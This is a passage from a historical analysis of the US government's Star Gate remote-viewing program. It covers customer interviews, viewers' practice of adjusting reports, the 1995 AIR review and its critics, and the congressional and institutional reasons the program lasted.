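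Organisation B tried hardest to help the viewers. When its blind requests produced nothing, its people met the viewers and gave them a photograph of one man and other facts about him, hoping to learn what he was doing. That didn't work either. A viewer once drew something that looked like a ship the organisation knew, but the drawing contained too little to act on. One supporter in the group suggested that the government might have hired the wrong psychics and should look for others.

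The most favourable customer was the manager of a unit that tracked criminal organisations, apparently the same man who had the final say at Organisation C. His analysts mostly had indirect evidence, such as shipping patterns and business ownership records. When they wanted to know what part a named person played, they could ask the viewers, and he found the answers useful as background, but not for locating something on board a ship. When other sources confirmed part of a report, he asked the viewers for more, but usually nobody could confirm the rest.

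That is the best case for the service, and it is rather weak. A guess about a man's role in a smuggling ring is hard to check, and the viewers knew what sort of ring the unit investigated. AIR suspected that a perceptive analyst could have supplied as much without remote viewing.

Several customers came to the program with high hopes from media coverage. People at B, C and E all mentioned reports that psychics had helped the police. Nobody at these organisations seems to have asked the program for its record of hits and misses, and it had no scores before 1994.

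### A free service for people with no other leads

Customers paid nothing for the viewers' work, and *Star Gate Operational User Interview* (1995) records that one was willing to try them partly for that reason and partly because "grasping at straws" was not unreasonable in such difficult work. The compiler used the same phrase about customers in general and added that free access encouraged a "who knows" kind of support. A decade earlier, according to Mörck, the head of the CIA's operations directorate knew that the signal was weaker than he had hoped but wanted to keep using viewers when his people had "no other recourse and still feel a need to act".

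All the customers said they would consider using viewers again. AIR then asked whether they would pay.

- A would pay if the price was not too high.
- B would not, unless the program could show a history of success.
- C's manager would, but said that his superiors wouldn't until the method had more credibility.
- E would not, although its representative was still "willing to try anything".

The answers about payment are more informative than the answers about future use, because a customer can accept a free report without believing it. They also weaken the argument that customers who came back must have been satisfied. C had sent tasks in the late 1980s and stopped because it had no way to give feedback. B had sent some in 1991 and stopped for two years. Both returned after the manager visited them to find more business. He had taken over in 1991 with a background in human intelligence, and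 he approached ten groups. Three never used the service, two used it once and five used it repeatedly. He told AIR that much of his success in recruiting them was due to the mandate from Congress.

Even a free report takes time to check. Suppose that one report in fifty contains a useful lead and that each report takes a day to check. The customer then spends fifty working days for every useful lead, much of that time on false ones. The compiler called the wrong statements "disinformation" because an analyst who can't tell which parts of a report are wrong may have to investigate all of them. No one recorded the time spent on checking, which would have been a better guide to the program's value than the scores were.

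### Reports changed to fit the facts

The three viewers had each been in the program for at least five years. They had trained for six to eighteen months, first on beacons and then on real targets. One used map coordinates and meditation, another used relaxation and meditation, and the third used channelling and automatic writing, in which a person writes without consciously choosing the words. They told AIR that the work was exhausting and that repetitive tasks and the pressure of evaluation made their results worse. They also said that the customers asked for the wrong things. In their experience, remote viewing was not suited to finding out people's activities or the exact positions of objects, which intelligence officers wanted to know.

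The viewers also said that they sometimes changed their reports to match what they already knew about the target when a session had produced something different. They considered this appropriate. Earlier managers had also edited reports, which the viewers liked less because the edits could remove something significant.

Suppose a viewer knows that the target is a ship but has an impression of a desert. If the viewer reports the desert, the customer can see that the session has failed. Writing about water instead removes that warning, and the customer may trust the rest of the report more because it agrees with what is already known.

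When viewers adjust their reports to fit information from the customer, they create a problem for intelligence work, even if nobody cares about psychic powers. The manager said that customers mainly used the viewings to confirm or extend what they already had. An adjusted report repeats the customer's own information as if it came from a second source, so the customer becomes more confident without having learned anything.

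Mumford and colleagues accepted that the changes to the reports might have been reasonable in the circumstances, but concluded that they made it impossible to tell what remote viewing had contributed. Nobody counted how many reports had been changed, so this uncertainty applies to all 99 accuracy scores. Archiving the raw session notes with the final reports would have shown which parts of each report came from the session.

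### Whether anyone acted on a viewing

AIR's most damaging finding was that no customer had ever used a viewing to guide an intelligence operation. Most of the interviews support this. The note-taker at the meeting with Organisation B summed up its results as "no action ever taken as a result of Star Gate information". E never sent its surveillance teams anywhere because of a report. A had only run trials, and the manager could not recall a decision based mainly on a viewing.

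Organisation C may be an exception. Its manager said that some of the viewers' material had gone into the "target packages" his organisation gave to field operatives. He had no audit trail, so he couldn't show which statements had gone in, whether anyone had relied on them or whether they had turned out to be true. An operative might, for example, have watched a pier after reading in a package that a suspect kept goods near it, but nobody could now establish whether this happened. It is also unclear whether the operatives knew where the statements came from, since the program's secrecy limited what C could pass on.

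The manager gave AIR another reason for caution when he said that customers had sometimes used viewings as a prompt for gathering more intelligence. The compiler, however, wrote that no report had ever been specific enough for a customer to send other sources to check it. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if the prompting was very loose. AIR also never interviewed Organisation D, which had given the highest accuracy scores.

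A clearer counterexample, in which a user acted on a viewing, comes from a few years earlier. *User interview* (1995), a memo dated 25 August 1995, records a telephone conversation with a retired officer who had run Coast Guard intelligence at a site on the West Coast. He recalled using the program's viewers three or four years before. His crews boarded merchant ships and searched the places the viewers had indicated for the kinds of material they had described.

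He said it was open to interpretation whether any of the searches had succeeded, but probably none had. The viewers once described a white powder on a particular ship, where the crew found exotic animals and some sort of powder that wasn't a drug. He still believed there was something in remote viewing, partly because a viewer had once described a ship so exactly that he was convinced when he saw it. His superior was interested at first, probably because anything so secret seemed likely to be good, but lost interest when the viewers didn't produce results.

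The caller wondered whether the officer was doing a favour for an old friend, the program's former sponsor at DIA. Admitting that the searches had probably failed would not have helped that friend, which makes that part of the officer's account easier to believe. AIR did not include the conversation among the interviews it printed, although it took place a month before the final report.

"Never used" is therefore too strong for the program as a whole. It would be more accurate to say that AIR's inquiries found no documented case in which acting on a viewing had helped. AIR defined actionable intelligence partly by whether somebody had acted on it, and by that definition the Coast Guard searches would count as a success. But a customer who trusts a viewing may act on it even if it is wrong. The useful figure would have been how often crews found contraband on ships the viewers had picked,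 compared with ships the Coast Guard searched for ordinary reasons.

The officer's account also shows what AIR lost by interviewing only people involved when the program stopped. AIR reasonably argued that memories fade and old claims are hard to verify, but this choice left the review with evidence from a bad period. By the early 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the unit had poor morale, uneven management and few accurate results. Mörck notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff once rated the viewers' work on the Iranian hostages as good as their other sources. That rating is hard to reconcile with the Joint Staff's own count of 112 wrong reports out of 202, but it shows that earlier customers could be more generous than those of 1995.

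A few of the older tasks could still have provided a test that didn't rely on anyone's memory. Between October 1990 and January 1991 the viewers answered questions about the Middle East, and in 1994 they made predictions about North Korea. The compiler noted that someone could compare these answers and predictions with what happened, but left this to a later study "if any sponsor is interested".

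## How the 1995 review was set up, disputed and used to close the program

A later study of the old predictions would have needed a sponsor, and in 1995 that was supposed to be the CIA, which didn't want the program.

### The order to move Star Gate

In the summer of 1994 the Senate Appropriations Committee evidently expected Star Gate to continue. It set aside $500,000 for the program in the coming fiscal year and let it keep its ten posts at DIA. The CIA's *Stargate* (1994) records the committee's instructions. The senators complained of an "obvious reluctance" among DIA's leaders to support the program. They asked the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, for a review of everything the program had produced in 20 years, and they wanted his declassification committee to determine which parts could be made public. They also told DIA to pursue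 open cooperation with the Russian program.

The negotiators who settled the final budget added the transfer. They reasoned that after the Cold War the program suited the CIA better than the military services, and they ordered the DIA to hand over the ten posts and the $500,000 by 1 July 1995.

The first technical analysis that Congress received was drawn from material supplied by the contractor, SAIC. DIA included the analysis in its reply, which a defence intelligence official forwarded in March (Long, 1995, *Star Gate*). SAIC had concluded that its evidence met every recognised statistical and methodological standard, and that neither poor design nor fraud could explain the results. Congress had earlier asked for a research plan under which neutral scientists would check the work. DIA published one in June 1994 but did not carry it out after the new instructions arrived.

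### From the National Research Council to AIR

The CIA gave the review to its Office of Research and Development, which hoped the National Research Council would repeat its 1988 review. According to the CIA's *Star Gate Transfer Chronology* (1995), the council had recruited four reviewers by mid-March: Utts and Palmer, who had defended parapsychology, and Hyman and Alcock, who were critics of it. According to CIA slides for a later briefing (1995), Richard D'Amato of the Appropriations Committee staff agreed on 27 March that no resources should move until the panel had finished.

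On 1 May the council refused, saying its 1988 report had settled the matter. CIA staff met AIR the next day, and one official recommended hiring it at once. In the CIA's *Star Gate Review Contract* (1995), the official pointed out that AIR's president, David Goslin, had been directly involved in the 1988 study. AIR thought it could hire every reviewer the council had approached and finish in half the time for less money. The study would carry AIR's name instead of the council's, but it "should be substantively equivalent". In hindsight that phrase looks like a prediction of the verdict, but it could equally mean that the study would have the same scope and standing, which anyone proposing a replacement contractor would have to promise.

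In mid-May DIA told the CIA that it would move the viewers to other jobs because the review could not finish by 1 July. The CIA agreed, and DIA ended the viewers' work before anyone had signed a contract to evaluate them.

On 22 May seven staff members of the Senate Intelligence Committee questioned the CIA about the plan. According to the CIA (1995), they asked whether the program had ever produced a documented success, and why anyone should repeat a study the council had turned down. A CIA briefer answered that the 1988 study had dealt with an Army program and that nobody had reviewed Star Gate itself. In the CIA's *Star Gate* memo of May 1995, the head of the research office advised accepting the council's verdict and refusing the program without further review.

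### How the panel worked

AIR signed the contract on 1 June. The CIA's *Statement of Work* (1995) called for an unbiased panel of world-class experts to judge whether the program helped to collect intelligence and which lines of research should continue. AIR would also draft a plan for future work if the findings warranted one. The research office expected the work to take less than half a year of one person's time.

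The panel worked from unclassified research reports. The CIA's *Unclassified Star Gate, and Related Documents Available for Review by AIR Committee* (1995) lists 76 reports by SRI and SAIC, with up to nine more to come, which fits the total of about 80 publications that Mumford and colleagues give. One document stayed classified, so Mumford read it and summarized it for the other panel members.

The panel first met on 25 July, in Palo Alto. Utts and Hyman agreed to write independent reports on the same four questions:

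- whether there was a statistically significant effect
- whether something paranormal had caused it
- what mechanism might explain it, and under what conditions it appeared
- what the findings implied for practical use

They exchanged reports, and the panel then held a series of conference calls to find out where the two disagreed and why. If they still disagreed, the AIR members would write an addendum saying whose position was better supported. Lincoln Moses, an emeritus statistician at Stanford, gave advice but did not take part in the calls.

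AIR's own staff separately assessed whether remote viewing was useful, using earlier research, interviews and the customers' scores. AIR could therefore advise against using it without deciding whether it existed.

### Who was independent

The CIA's research office described the panel in *Proposed Star Gate Management Strategy* as totally external, working in an open forum and without a stake in the program's future. None of the six members worked for the CIA or DIA. But they met in private, and AIR could not release anything until the sponsoring agencies had heard the results.

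Utts had worked at SRI, and part of the evidence she assessed was an analysis of SRI's experiments that she had written with May and others. She and May also published a paper on a theory of psychic functioning in 1995, which is listed with her work in UC Irvine's *Papers Related to the 1995 Review of the Government Stargate Program*. Hyman had led the psychic part of the 1988 study, so a favourable finding would have meant revising a verdict he had helped to write. Those ties roughly balance, and they were hard to avoid because few people who knew the research well had no prior opinion of it.

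Goslin's connection to the 1988 study is more troubling, because AIR had the deciding vote. He oversaw that study as executive director of the council's commission on behavioural sciences. Mumford and Rose were new to the subject, and none of the tiebreakers had a comparable connection to Utts's side. Mumford and colleagues did disclose Goslin's role on the first page of their history.

The council's 1988 report had called the case for remote viewing "virtually nonexistent", but AIR accepted that viewers had scored hits more often than chance would predict. This counts against the suspicion that Goslin was protecting his earlier work, though AIR could hardly have denied the effect once Hyman had accepted it.

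On 22 September Mumford (1995) sent the CIA two copies of the draft. He called the conclusions "solid" but added that "Ray and Jessica" (Hyman and Utts) still had to check the material. Both experts had already been consulted at length, and Hyman's report is dated 11 September. They were advisers and had no vote on AIR's conclusions. Still, Utts had little chance to change a conclusion by checking the text in the final week, when the CIA already had the draft.

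In its *Star Gate* memo of 27 September 1995, the CIA's research office called the review complete and recommended ending the program. The memo is dated two days before the final report. The office quoted AIR as finding no evidence about the "sources or origins" of the phenomenon, but the final report has "origins or nature", which suggests that the office was quoting the draft.

AIR's review of the program's usefulness was less independent than its review of the science. The CIA had started its own analysis of the customers' scores in April, before it approached AIR, and AIR then re-examined that analysis. It is also unclear who interviewed the customers. Mumford and colleagues write that an AIR scientist did, but in a progress memo that summer the CIA credited its own research office with completing the interviews. Perhaps people from both took part. Either way, the CIA helped gather the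 evidence on usefulness, which mattered most to its decision.

The choice of users to interview should have favoured the program. According to the briefing slides in the CIA's *Star Gate*, DIA's program manager was asked to name the users most favourable to it. If so, it is odd that AIR never spoke to Organisation D, whose accuracy scores were the best.

### The objections of May and Smith

May became the review's most persistent critic. The Society for Scientific Exploration's *Former Directors Dispute Conclusions of Government ESP Program Review by CIA* (1996) summarizes his argument that the CIA excluded nearly all the good data and the key witnesses because it wanted grounds for closing the program. Paul Smith, the former Army viewer, made similar complaints in a multi-part commentary.

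#### The period AIR examined

In *Star Gate*, May objects that AIR judged the operations by 40 of many hundreds of tasks, all 40 from 1994 onwards. AIR did not interview McMoneagle or the officers responsible for his Legion of Merit, although May says someone asked for McMoneagle to be interviewed.

May also describes better-designed tests from the 1980s. Starting in 1986, the Air Force paid for three trials, one a year, in which a viewer tried to describe the surroundings of a person identified only by a Social Security number. The Air Force rated in advance how relevant each item on a long list was to the target. An analyst who didn't know the target then rated how clearly each item appeared in the viewer's response. When the target was a microwave device in New Mexico, McMoneagle's response covered 80 percent of the target's elements, and 69 percent of what he described was correct. May's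 rule of thumb is that chance alone would produce about 33 percent on each measure.

The customers' 1994 scores lacked this kind of advance list and blind comparison. But May reports figures for only one of the three trials, and he bases the level expected by chance on laboratory experience rather than on unrelated responses scored against the same device.

The objection is right about the program's history, because AIR's evidence can't support a verdict on 20 years of operations. But the CIA only had to decide whether to take on three particular viewers in 1995, and McMoneagle's work before he retired in 1984 is weak evidence about them.

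#### Unread papers and little time

Smith complains in *Scraps & Crumbs* that the reviewers had only about six weeks and looked closely at just ten experiments. The dates support his complaint about time, since the panel first met seven weeks before the date on Hyman's report. Reading 80 publications in that time would have meant more than eleven a week, many of them covering several experiments. However, AIR received its first documents on 14 June, so the two experts may have started reading before the panel met.

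Utts and Hyman had agreed to examine all the program's documents, but Smith quotes Hyman as later admitting that he "didn't have time" to look into three large cartons of them. Hyman still wrote that the older experiments suffered from methodological inadequacies, though he could not know whether this was true of the experiments he hadn't read about.

The cartons probably held some of the most useful criticism available. Under its 1986 contract, the Army set up a committee of scientists, first twelve and later five, who had to be sceptical but open-minded. They approved each experiment's design and reviewed each final report in writing, and May says SRI printed their comments as appendices. May paid the members out of his own contract, and they rarely used their right to visit unannounced, so they could not replace outside reviewers. But Hyman could have learned from their comments what other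 sceptics thought of the SRI work he was dismissing.

Smith goes too far when he says that the reviewers ignored May's alternative. In a June 1995 fax, May had proposed using the 1989 analysis of all SRI's experiments instead of a hand-picked ten, and Utts used that analysis in her report. The choice of SAIC's complete output, including failures, was not arbitrary either. Smith thought these experiments were a poor choice, and in *Addendum & Corrections* he calls them interesting but of limited value for establishing that remote viewing is real.

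Reading more might have improved Hyman's report without changing AIR's ruling. He had already accepted that luck did not explain the results, and further positive results from the same team would only have strengthened that point. The cartons could have answered his main objection only if they contained successes with independent judges or from independent laboratories.

May's most serious charge concerns the operational files. He writes that Fort Meade sent about 35 sealed boxes to the CIA for the evaluation, and that two colleagues with official access found them all still sealed two years later. He concludes that "The fix was in!" May heard this from people he doesn't name, and the boxes may have arrived too late to be used. DIA's *Transfer of Project Star Gate Files* (1995) shows that the agency was still dealing with the transfer on 16 October, more than two weeks after AIR had finished.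 A CIA contractor had also spent the spring at Fort Meade listing program documents, so a sealed box in 1997 doesn't prove that nobody had read its contents before they were packed.

Even so, May is right about the main point, because Mumford and colleagues describe their evidence on usefulness in detail and it includes no operational files from before 1994. May says his colleagues needed only minutes to find proof of valuable successes in the boxes, but he doesn't describe any of them.

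#### Whether the CIA had already decided

The research office's memos are the best evidence for a decision made in advance.

| Date in 1995 | What the research office wrote | Stage of the review |
|---|---|---|
| May | Refuse the program now; AIR may well agree with the 1988 report | AIR preparing a proposal |
| 7 June | AIR will probably find no utility; if it doesn't, the CIA will plan how to use the staff | Contract six days old |
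| 20 June | Ask Congress to end the program at once | Panel had not met |
| 27 September | End operations and research | Draft complete |

The head of the office gave several reasons against continuing the program in the CIA's *Star Gate* memo of 20 June 1995. The Pentagon's inspector general had strongly recommended closure in 1989, customers made too few requests to keep the viewers busy full time, and no customer had given a report the top score for value. Neither the CIA's operations directorate nor its analysts wanted the service. The office also expected AIR to find that remote viewing had no scientific merit.

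So the people who commissioned the review had made up their minds, but the papers contain no instruction telling AIR what to find. The office at least allowed for a favourable result in the CIA's *Star Gate* working paper of 7 June 1995. The CIA (1995) saw no reason to keep the findings secret in answers it prepared for reporters on 12 June. The office's forecast was also partly wrong, since AIR accepted the statistical effect.

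The 20 June memo offered the CIA's executive director a choice between finishing the review and asking Congress to end the program immediately. The signature lines for both options are blank in the released copy. The review went ahead, but it isn't clear whether the director chose that option or the office continued without a decision.

### If Utts was right

Mumford and colleagues argued that remote viewing would fail as an intelligence tool even if the laboratory effect were paranormal. Some of the best support for this comes from May, who concedes that in all its years of research his team never found a reliable way to tell in advance whether a response was any good. He also imagines a viewer who describes a hidden Soviet submarine perfectly, down to what the crew had for dinner, but sees only water when asked to look outside. The Navy couldn't use that description to find the submarine.

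AIR's argument doesn't rule out that a weak ability might become useful through repetition. May describes a test for a government study of the MX missile, which planners considered hiding by moving it among many shelters. Psychics tried to find a hypothetical missile among ten locations. They succeeded in all 12 trials, using 452 guesses in total, or about 38 per trial.

The method is sound if the ability is real. Suppose a quarter of the guesses pick the right shelter and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. After 38 guesses, the right shelter would have nine or ten and each of the others about three. SAIC's later experiment with repeated guessing was much less encouraging, because only one of three people did better than chance. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, but customers in 1994 mostly asked for open descriptions.

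May thinks about 15 percent of the operational viewings were as good as reconnaissance photographs. If proven, that rate would matter more than any laboratory result and would overturn AIR's finding on usefulness, because an agency with no other lead on a hostage would gladly search seven houses to find the right one. But May gives no list of cases from which anyone could check his figure. Utts's laboratory results don't establish such a rate. They show a modest advantage in matching descriptions to one of a few pictures, so she could be right about them without contradicting AIR's finding.

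### The closing decision

On 27 September the research office recommended that the intelligence agencies stop both remote viewing operations and research, and that the CIA spend nothing on studying foreign parapsychology. AIR's report did not cover foreign work, so the recommendation on foreign parapsychology was based on a separate study of Russian research. Star Gate officers on loan from DIA to the CIA wrote most of that study, and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, oversaw it. The CIA's analysts concluded from the study that Russian parapsychology was a low threat.

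The office left open the possibility of research outside the intelligence agencies. Its briefing slides said that Utts, Hyman and AIR all considered a new, independent judge necessary for the experiments. But the office proposed spending only on declassification, which would take four person-years of work and about $400,000 in each of the next two fiscal years. It proposed no money for the inexpensive test that Utts and Hyman both wanted done first.

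The CIA released AIR's report on 28 November. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said on Nightline that evening that he knew of no documented case in which such work had contributed significantly to a policy decision. May, who appeared on the same show against his managers' orders, calls that false and says Gates had been briefed on examples.

The program's closure was already well advanced when the review confirmed it. SAIC's contract had run out in December 1994, and DIA had decided to reassign the viewers before AIR was hired. The CIA formally took over Star Gate on 1 July, but the viewers never moved there.

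AIR's report gave the CIA a reason for closing the program that it could present to Congress. The research office had warned that immediate closure might be unpopular with the committees, especially Appropriations, and that a negative review would put the agency "on very firm ground". Without a negative review, the senators who had ordered the transfer could have insisted that it go ahead. A favourable report might not have saved the program, because the CIA would still have needed a directorate willing to run it.

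The research office counted 43 boxes of records to declassify. The agency released many of the papers in 2000 and put the collection online in January 2017, as part of an archive of 12,473 documents, according to IRVA's *CIA Star Gate Archives*, a guide by the remote viewers' association. Researchers can now score some of the older operations that AIR left out, but censors have removed the names of some targets, so nobody can tell whether the viewer was right in those cases.

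## Why the program lasted: Congress, rivalry and secrecy

By 1995 the program had survived the loss of its first sponsor and a negative outside review. The CIA stopped funding it in 1977, and in 1988 the National Research Council found no scientific reason to believe in psychic powers. Defense Intelligence Agency figures show that spending fell from $2.3 million in fiscal 1987 to $1.15 million in fiscal 1988, but fiscal 1988 began in October 1987, before the council's report appeared. By 1991 spending was back up to $2 million.

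### How the CIA left

Kress blamed the CIA's retreat on circumstances, biases and fear of ridicule. He also mentioned the "Proxmire Effect", the fear that somebody would single out a research contract for public scorn. Senator William Proxmire gave Golden Fleece awards for wasteful government spending.

Fear of embarrassment almost ended the work in its first year. In May 1973 William Colby, then head of operations, asked the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, to approve a larger program. Kress soon heard that the project was too sensitive and potentially embarrassing to expand. Investigators were looking into the Watergate connections of the office that paid for it, and that same month Schlesinger told all employees to report anything illegal or improper. By the autumn Colby was director, both offices involved had new heads who liked the data, and planning for a bigger program began. Then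 both offices changed heads again. The new head of research, whose staff had doubts about the work, told Kress that he could not accept the reality of paranormal functioning, that he knew this was a bias, and that he would therefore follow his staff's advice.

Kress and two officers argued about a machine that cycled through four states while a person guessed the current one. One man tested at SRI was right 29 percent of the time over more than 2,500 trials, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The officers suggested that the machine wasn't truly random and that he had learned its patterns. Kress had the agency's computer staff check the recorded data, but they found no such patterns. He then ordered a retest, in which the man scored above 28 percent in another 2,500 trials. Chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in 3,000 such series. The officers answered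 that there must be some other flaw, but that it wasn't worth finding.

They may well have been right about the flaw, but nobody looked for it, and the CIA left the program without a finding that could have warned the next sponsor. In the CIA's *Stanford Research Institute (SRI) Investigation into Parapsychology* (1976), an officer of the technical service wrote that SRI had produced "overwhelming scientific evidence" of unexplained perception but had done little to make it more useful. He wanted the agency to restart the work, and he added that two Navy offices had decided to support SRI. In another CIA memo, Kress warned that ignoring the subject "would be a mistake which will be regretted".

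Kress's account is first-hand, and he was skeptical enough to suspect fraud when early results failed to repeat. But he wanted the research to continue, which gave him a reason to stress prejudice against it more than flaws in the work. By his own account, the research office's scientists had asked SRI for fewer and more rigorous experiments. Embarrassment and poor work probably both contributed.

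### The Soviet reports

Soviet research drew the CIA into the subject. According to Kress, Targ told CIA analysts in April 1972 that he knew people who had seen Soviet experiments, and the analysts obtained films of Russians apparently moving objects by "mental powers". The CIA made its first payment to SRI that August.

That winter two researchers at RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the Pentagon, assessed the Soviet effort for ARPA. In *Paranormal Phenomena*, Van Dyke and Juncosa (1973) judged that the visible effort was about as large as the American one, or perhaps a little smaller. Western visitors had reported estimates of 12 to 20 million roubles a year. The researchers calculated that, at the average cost of Soviet research, 2,700 roubles per employee, this would have paid for between four and seven thousand people, and no visitor had seen anything close to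 that. They called the estimate "grossly inflated", though they found more reliable reports that the government paid for two of the groups.

Van Dyke and Juncosa also traced the revival of Soviet interest to a false story. In the late 1950s, two French magazines reported successful telepathy experiments aboard the American submarine Nautilus. The US government denied the story, RAND's confidential sources backed the denial, and an American magazine exposed it as a fabrication in 1963. By then Soviet researchers had resumed work on telepathy after a break of about twenty years, and they were still asking American visitors about the Nautilus in the 1970s. Van Dyke and Juncosa advised remembering this episode before starting a real American program, in case that also led the Soviets to spend more.

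Later assessments were more alarming, but the evidence behind them was not much better. *Soviet and Czechoslovakian Parapsychology Research* (Maire and LaMothe, 1975), a study for the DIA, drew on intelligence reports and scientific journals but also on magazines, newspapers and personal communications. In November 1975 a CIA analyst found nothing in the open literature to show whether some promising Soviet work of the 1960s had stopped or continued in secret. The analyst added that if the work had continued with some success, the Soviets could be ahead.

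The CIA's *Soviet and East European Parapsychology Research* (1977) is the fullest account. The report describes a secret program of about ten research units, the largest with several hundred employees. The CIA's analysts relied heavily on interviews with recent émigrés, and acknowledged that much of their information about the sites dated from the 1960s and was second- or third-hand. They knew of no specific results from the secret work, but wrote that it "probably has had at least some success". One source had heard about a secret laboratory for black magic while he was waiting to leave the country, and the analysts acknowledged that he might have been the victim of disinformation.

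Analysts could reconcile almost anything the Soviets did with a secret Soviet program. They took a fall in publications as a sign that the work had gone secret, and the poor quality of what still appeared as "effective cover". When Soviet visitors asked Americans about their methods, the analysts thought that the Soviets were having difficulty or suspected a large covert American program, and probably both.

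Because the analysts had no Soviet results, they used American ones to judge what the Soviets might achieve. They thought it likely that remote viewing could yield useful intelligence, based on American experiments that were presumably SRI's. SRI's results therefore made the Soviet program look more dangerous, which was a reason to pay for more work at SRI.

Some Soviet laboratories are known to have studied these subjects, and a secret military program is plausible. The claim that it was making progress had almost no support, but the worry persisted. DIA was assessing foreign research and working on countermeasures in fiscal 1981, and Hanson (1985) reported for Reuters on a DIA document that expressed fear of a major Soviet "psychotronic" effort.

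Rivalry therefore explains the program's start and much of the 1980s well, but its last years poorly. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and the viewers worked for another three years. In 1994, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained, in instructions the CIA later released, that DIA had made only sporadic efforts to develop joint programs with the Russians and the Chinese. The senators protecting Star Gate evidently no longer saw it as an advantage to keep from rivals.

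### Supporters in Congress and in uniform

The Federation of American Scientists credits two Democrats, Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island and Representative Charles Rose of North Carolina, with sustaining the program. Dunning (2026) adds Christopher Green at the CIA, Jack Vorona at DIA and Major General Albert Stubblebine, who commanded Army intelligence from 1981 to 1984, in *The Men Who Walk Through Walls*. Stubblebine believed that people in the right state of mind could pass through walls, and tried to do so himself. By Dunning's account, he increased the number of viewers from a few to more than a dozen and paid for them from his command's budget.

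Dunning, who hosts a sceptical podcast, argues that a small, loud group of believers embraced psychic powers, not "the government". The budget papers contradict part of his story. He writes that the money had almost run out by 1981, but the Defense Intelligence Agency lists $850,000 from the Army for that fiscal year. He also writes that the program withered after Stubblebine retired, but the program's largest budgets on record before 1991 came in 1986 and 1987.

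The program also had help from officers who may not have believed in it. *Mind Blown* (Drummond, 2025), a master's thesis in history, describes a meeting in October 1979 at which generals, an admiral and scientific advisers discussed the program's future. They complained about the "gee whiz" attitude of researchers who cared more about how psychic powers worked than about making them usable. An officer could support the program without being convinced, as long as he thought the idea was worth another year.

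The evidence for Congress's role is much firmer. DIA marked the $2 million it received in each of fiscal 1991 and 1992 as congressional additions. From 1993 onwards the agency had to use its own money, and annual funding fell to between $500,000 and $650,000. Congress also helped to create demand. In fiscal 1992 it told DIA to find users across the intelligence agencies and to arrange taskings from the Special Operations Command, and DIA identified more than twelve users. In 1994 the Senate committee suggested that if DIA had trouble filling the ten posts, it could use them for liaison with user organisations.

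That spring the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) whether its managers would fund Star Gate in 1995 if they had no fiscal constraints, and at what level. In its *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence FY 1995 GDIP Budget* (1994), DIA replied that it had set up an advisory board, had kept the staff in place and would continue to evaluate the program's objectives. It did not say whether it would fund the program or name an amount, which suggests that it did not want the program.

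These papers leave little doubt that Congress kept the program going from 1991 on. They do not mention Pell or Rose, so the evidence for their personal influence comes from later summaries.

### Small sums, usually somebody else's

The Army's medical research funds supplied $6.35 million of the $15.0 million on DIA's list, and the congressional additions supplied another $4 million. Together they made up more than two-thirds of the total. DIA labelled only $1.75 million as its own, though it gave no source for the first five years. The customers paid nothing, and few of the people who ran or used the program had to give up anything else to keep it.

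Drummond argues that the low cost also explains why poor reviews had so little effect. The program needed no expensive equipment, so officials could concentrate on what it might one day deliver. This reading is sensible, but it is inferred from the size of the budget, and none of the budget papers records an official deciding to continue because the work was cheap.

Low cost didn't protect anyone from ridicule either, so a small budget was an advantage only while few outsiders knew what it paid for. Drummond notes that Star Gate's officials worried about a Golden Fleece award, as the CIA had worried about Proxmire even though its contracts came to less than a million dollars.

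### New sponsors and the old question

The program got several fresh starts as it moved between agencies. In the 1970s, the Navy wanted to know whether people could perceive distant images, and the Air Force wanted to know whether the phenomenon existed and could be useful for intelligence. In 1986, fourteen years after the CIA first paid SRI, the Army's medical program set out to document that psychic phenomena were "real and reproducible".

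The sponsors kept poor records of one another's findings. When the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its history of the program for the Senate in 1995, it stated four times that it had no further information about work done by the Navy, the Air Force and two Army organisations. SRI, the contractor, knew much more because it had worked for most of these sponsors. The people who had followed the results longest therefore also depended on the next contract.

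Some of the forgotten answers predated SRI's involvement. Kress describes a review that the CIA commissioned in the 1960s from Stephen Abrams, a parapsychologist at Oxford, who concluded that extrasensory perception was real but neither understood nor controllable. Intelligence officers were in nearly the same position thirty years later, when SAIC told DIA that the effect was statistically robust but "unreliable" compared with other physical systems.

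The gaps in the files are well documented, but it is much less clear whether anyone moved the program to escape a bad review. DIA took over in January 1985, soon after Stubblebine retired, and Congress ordered a "new" program just as the Army's five years of medical funding ran out. Both moves look like rescues, but the documents don't record the motives.

### What secrecy kept out

Until 1991 the program was a special access program, so even people with high clearances could not see the material unless somebody admitted them. Drummond observes that this made the operational results impossible to validate or debunk. The National Research Council's committee, for instance, could not use the Joint Staff's count of wrong hostage reports.

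Secrecy explains less about the laboratory. SRI could publish its basic research as long as it didn't reveal the intelligence agencies' involvement, and Puthoff and Targ published in *Nature* and other journals. Any university could have tried to repeat the beacon experiments, but Drummond writes that most scientists ignored them because they didn't think a replication was worth the time and money. Secrecy also wasn't what kept SRI from sending Marks its transcripts, since Hastings could lend him a set.

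Drummond also thinks that public exposure in 1992, after the Cold War, embarrassed officials into a more critical review. The dates fit the fall in funding, but parts of the story had been in the press since the 1970s. Kress cites an August 1977 *Washington Post* article, and Reuters covered DIA's fears in 1985. Exposure may have added to the pressure, but the 1994 papers show a more direct cause, which was that Congress wanted a review and DIA did not want the program.

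### No agreed way to fail

In 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee also asked for the program's performance criteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency described rules for selecting and training viewers, a form for customers' feedback and a certification scheme that the contractor was still developing. It did not mention a score viewers had to reach, or one that would lead the agency to end the program. When the committee asked whether the research was cost-effective, the agency said it had drafted a plan to look into this.

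The answer is strong evidence that the agency had no standard, because the committee had asked directly and the agency had every reason to produce one if it existed. Earlier records are consistent with this. According to DIA's own history, no one treated the evaluation of viewings as a separate task until fiscal 1982, a decade after the program began.

Without a standard, sponsors could change the program's aim when results disappointed them. In 1980 a Pentagon committee under Manfred Gale, a science adviser, recommended that DIA "not support scientific understanding" and instead develop remote viewing for operations. Six years later, still without a dependable service, the Army's medical program went back to looking for mechanisms. Drummond found that reviewers from 1979 to 1994 kept saying a working force of psychic spies would soon exist.

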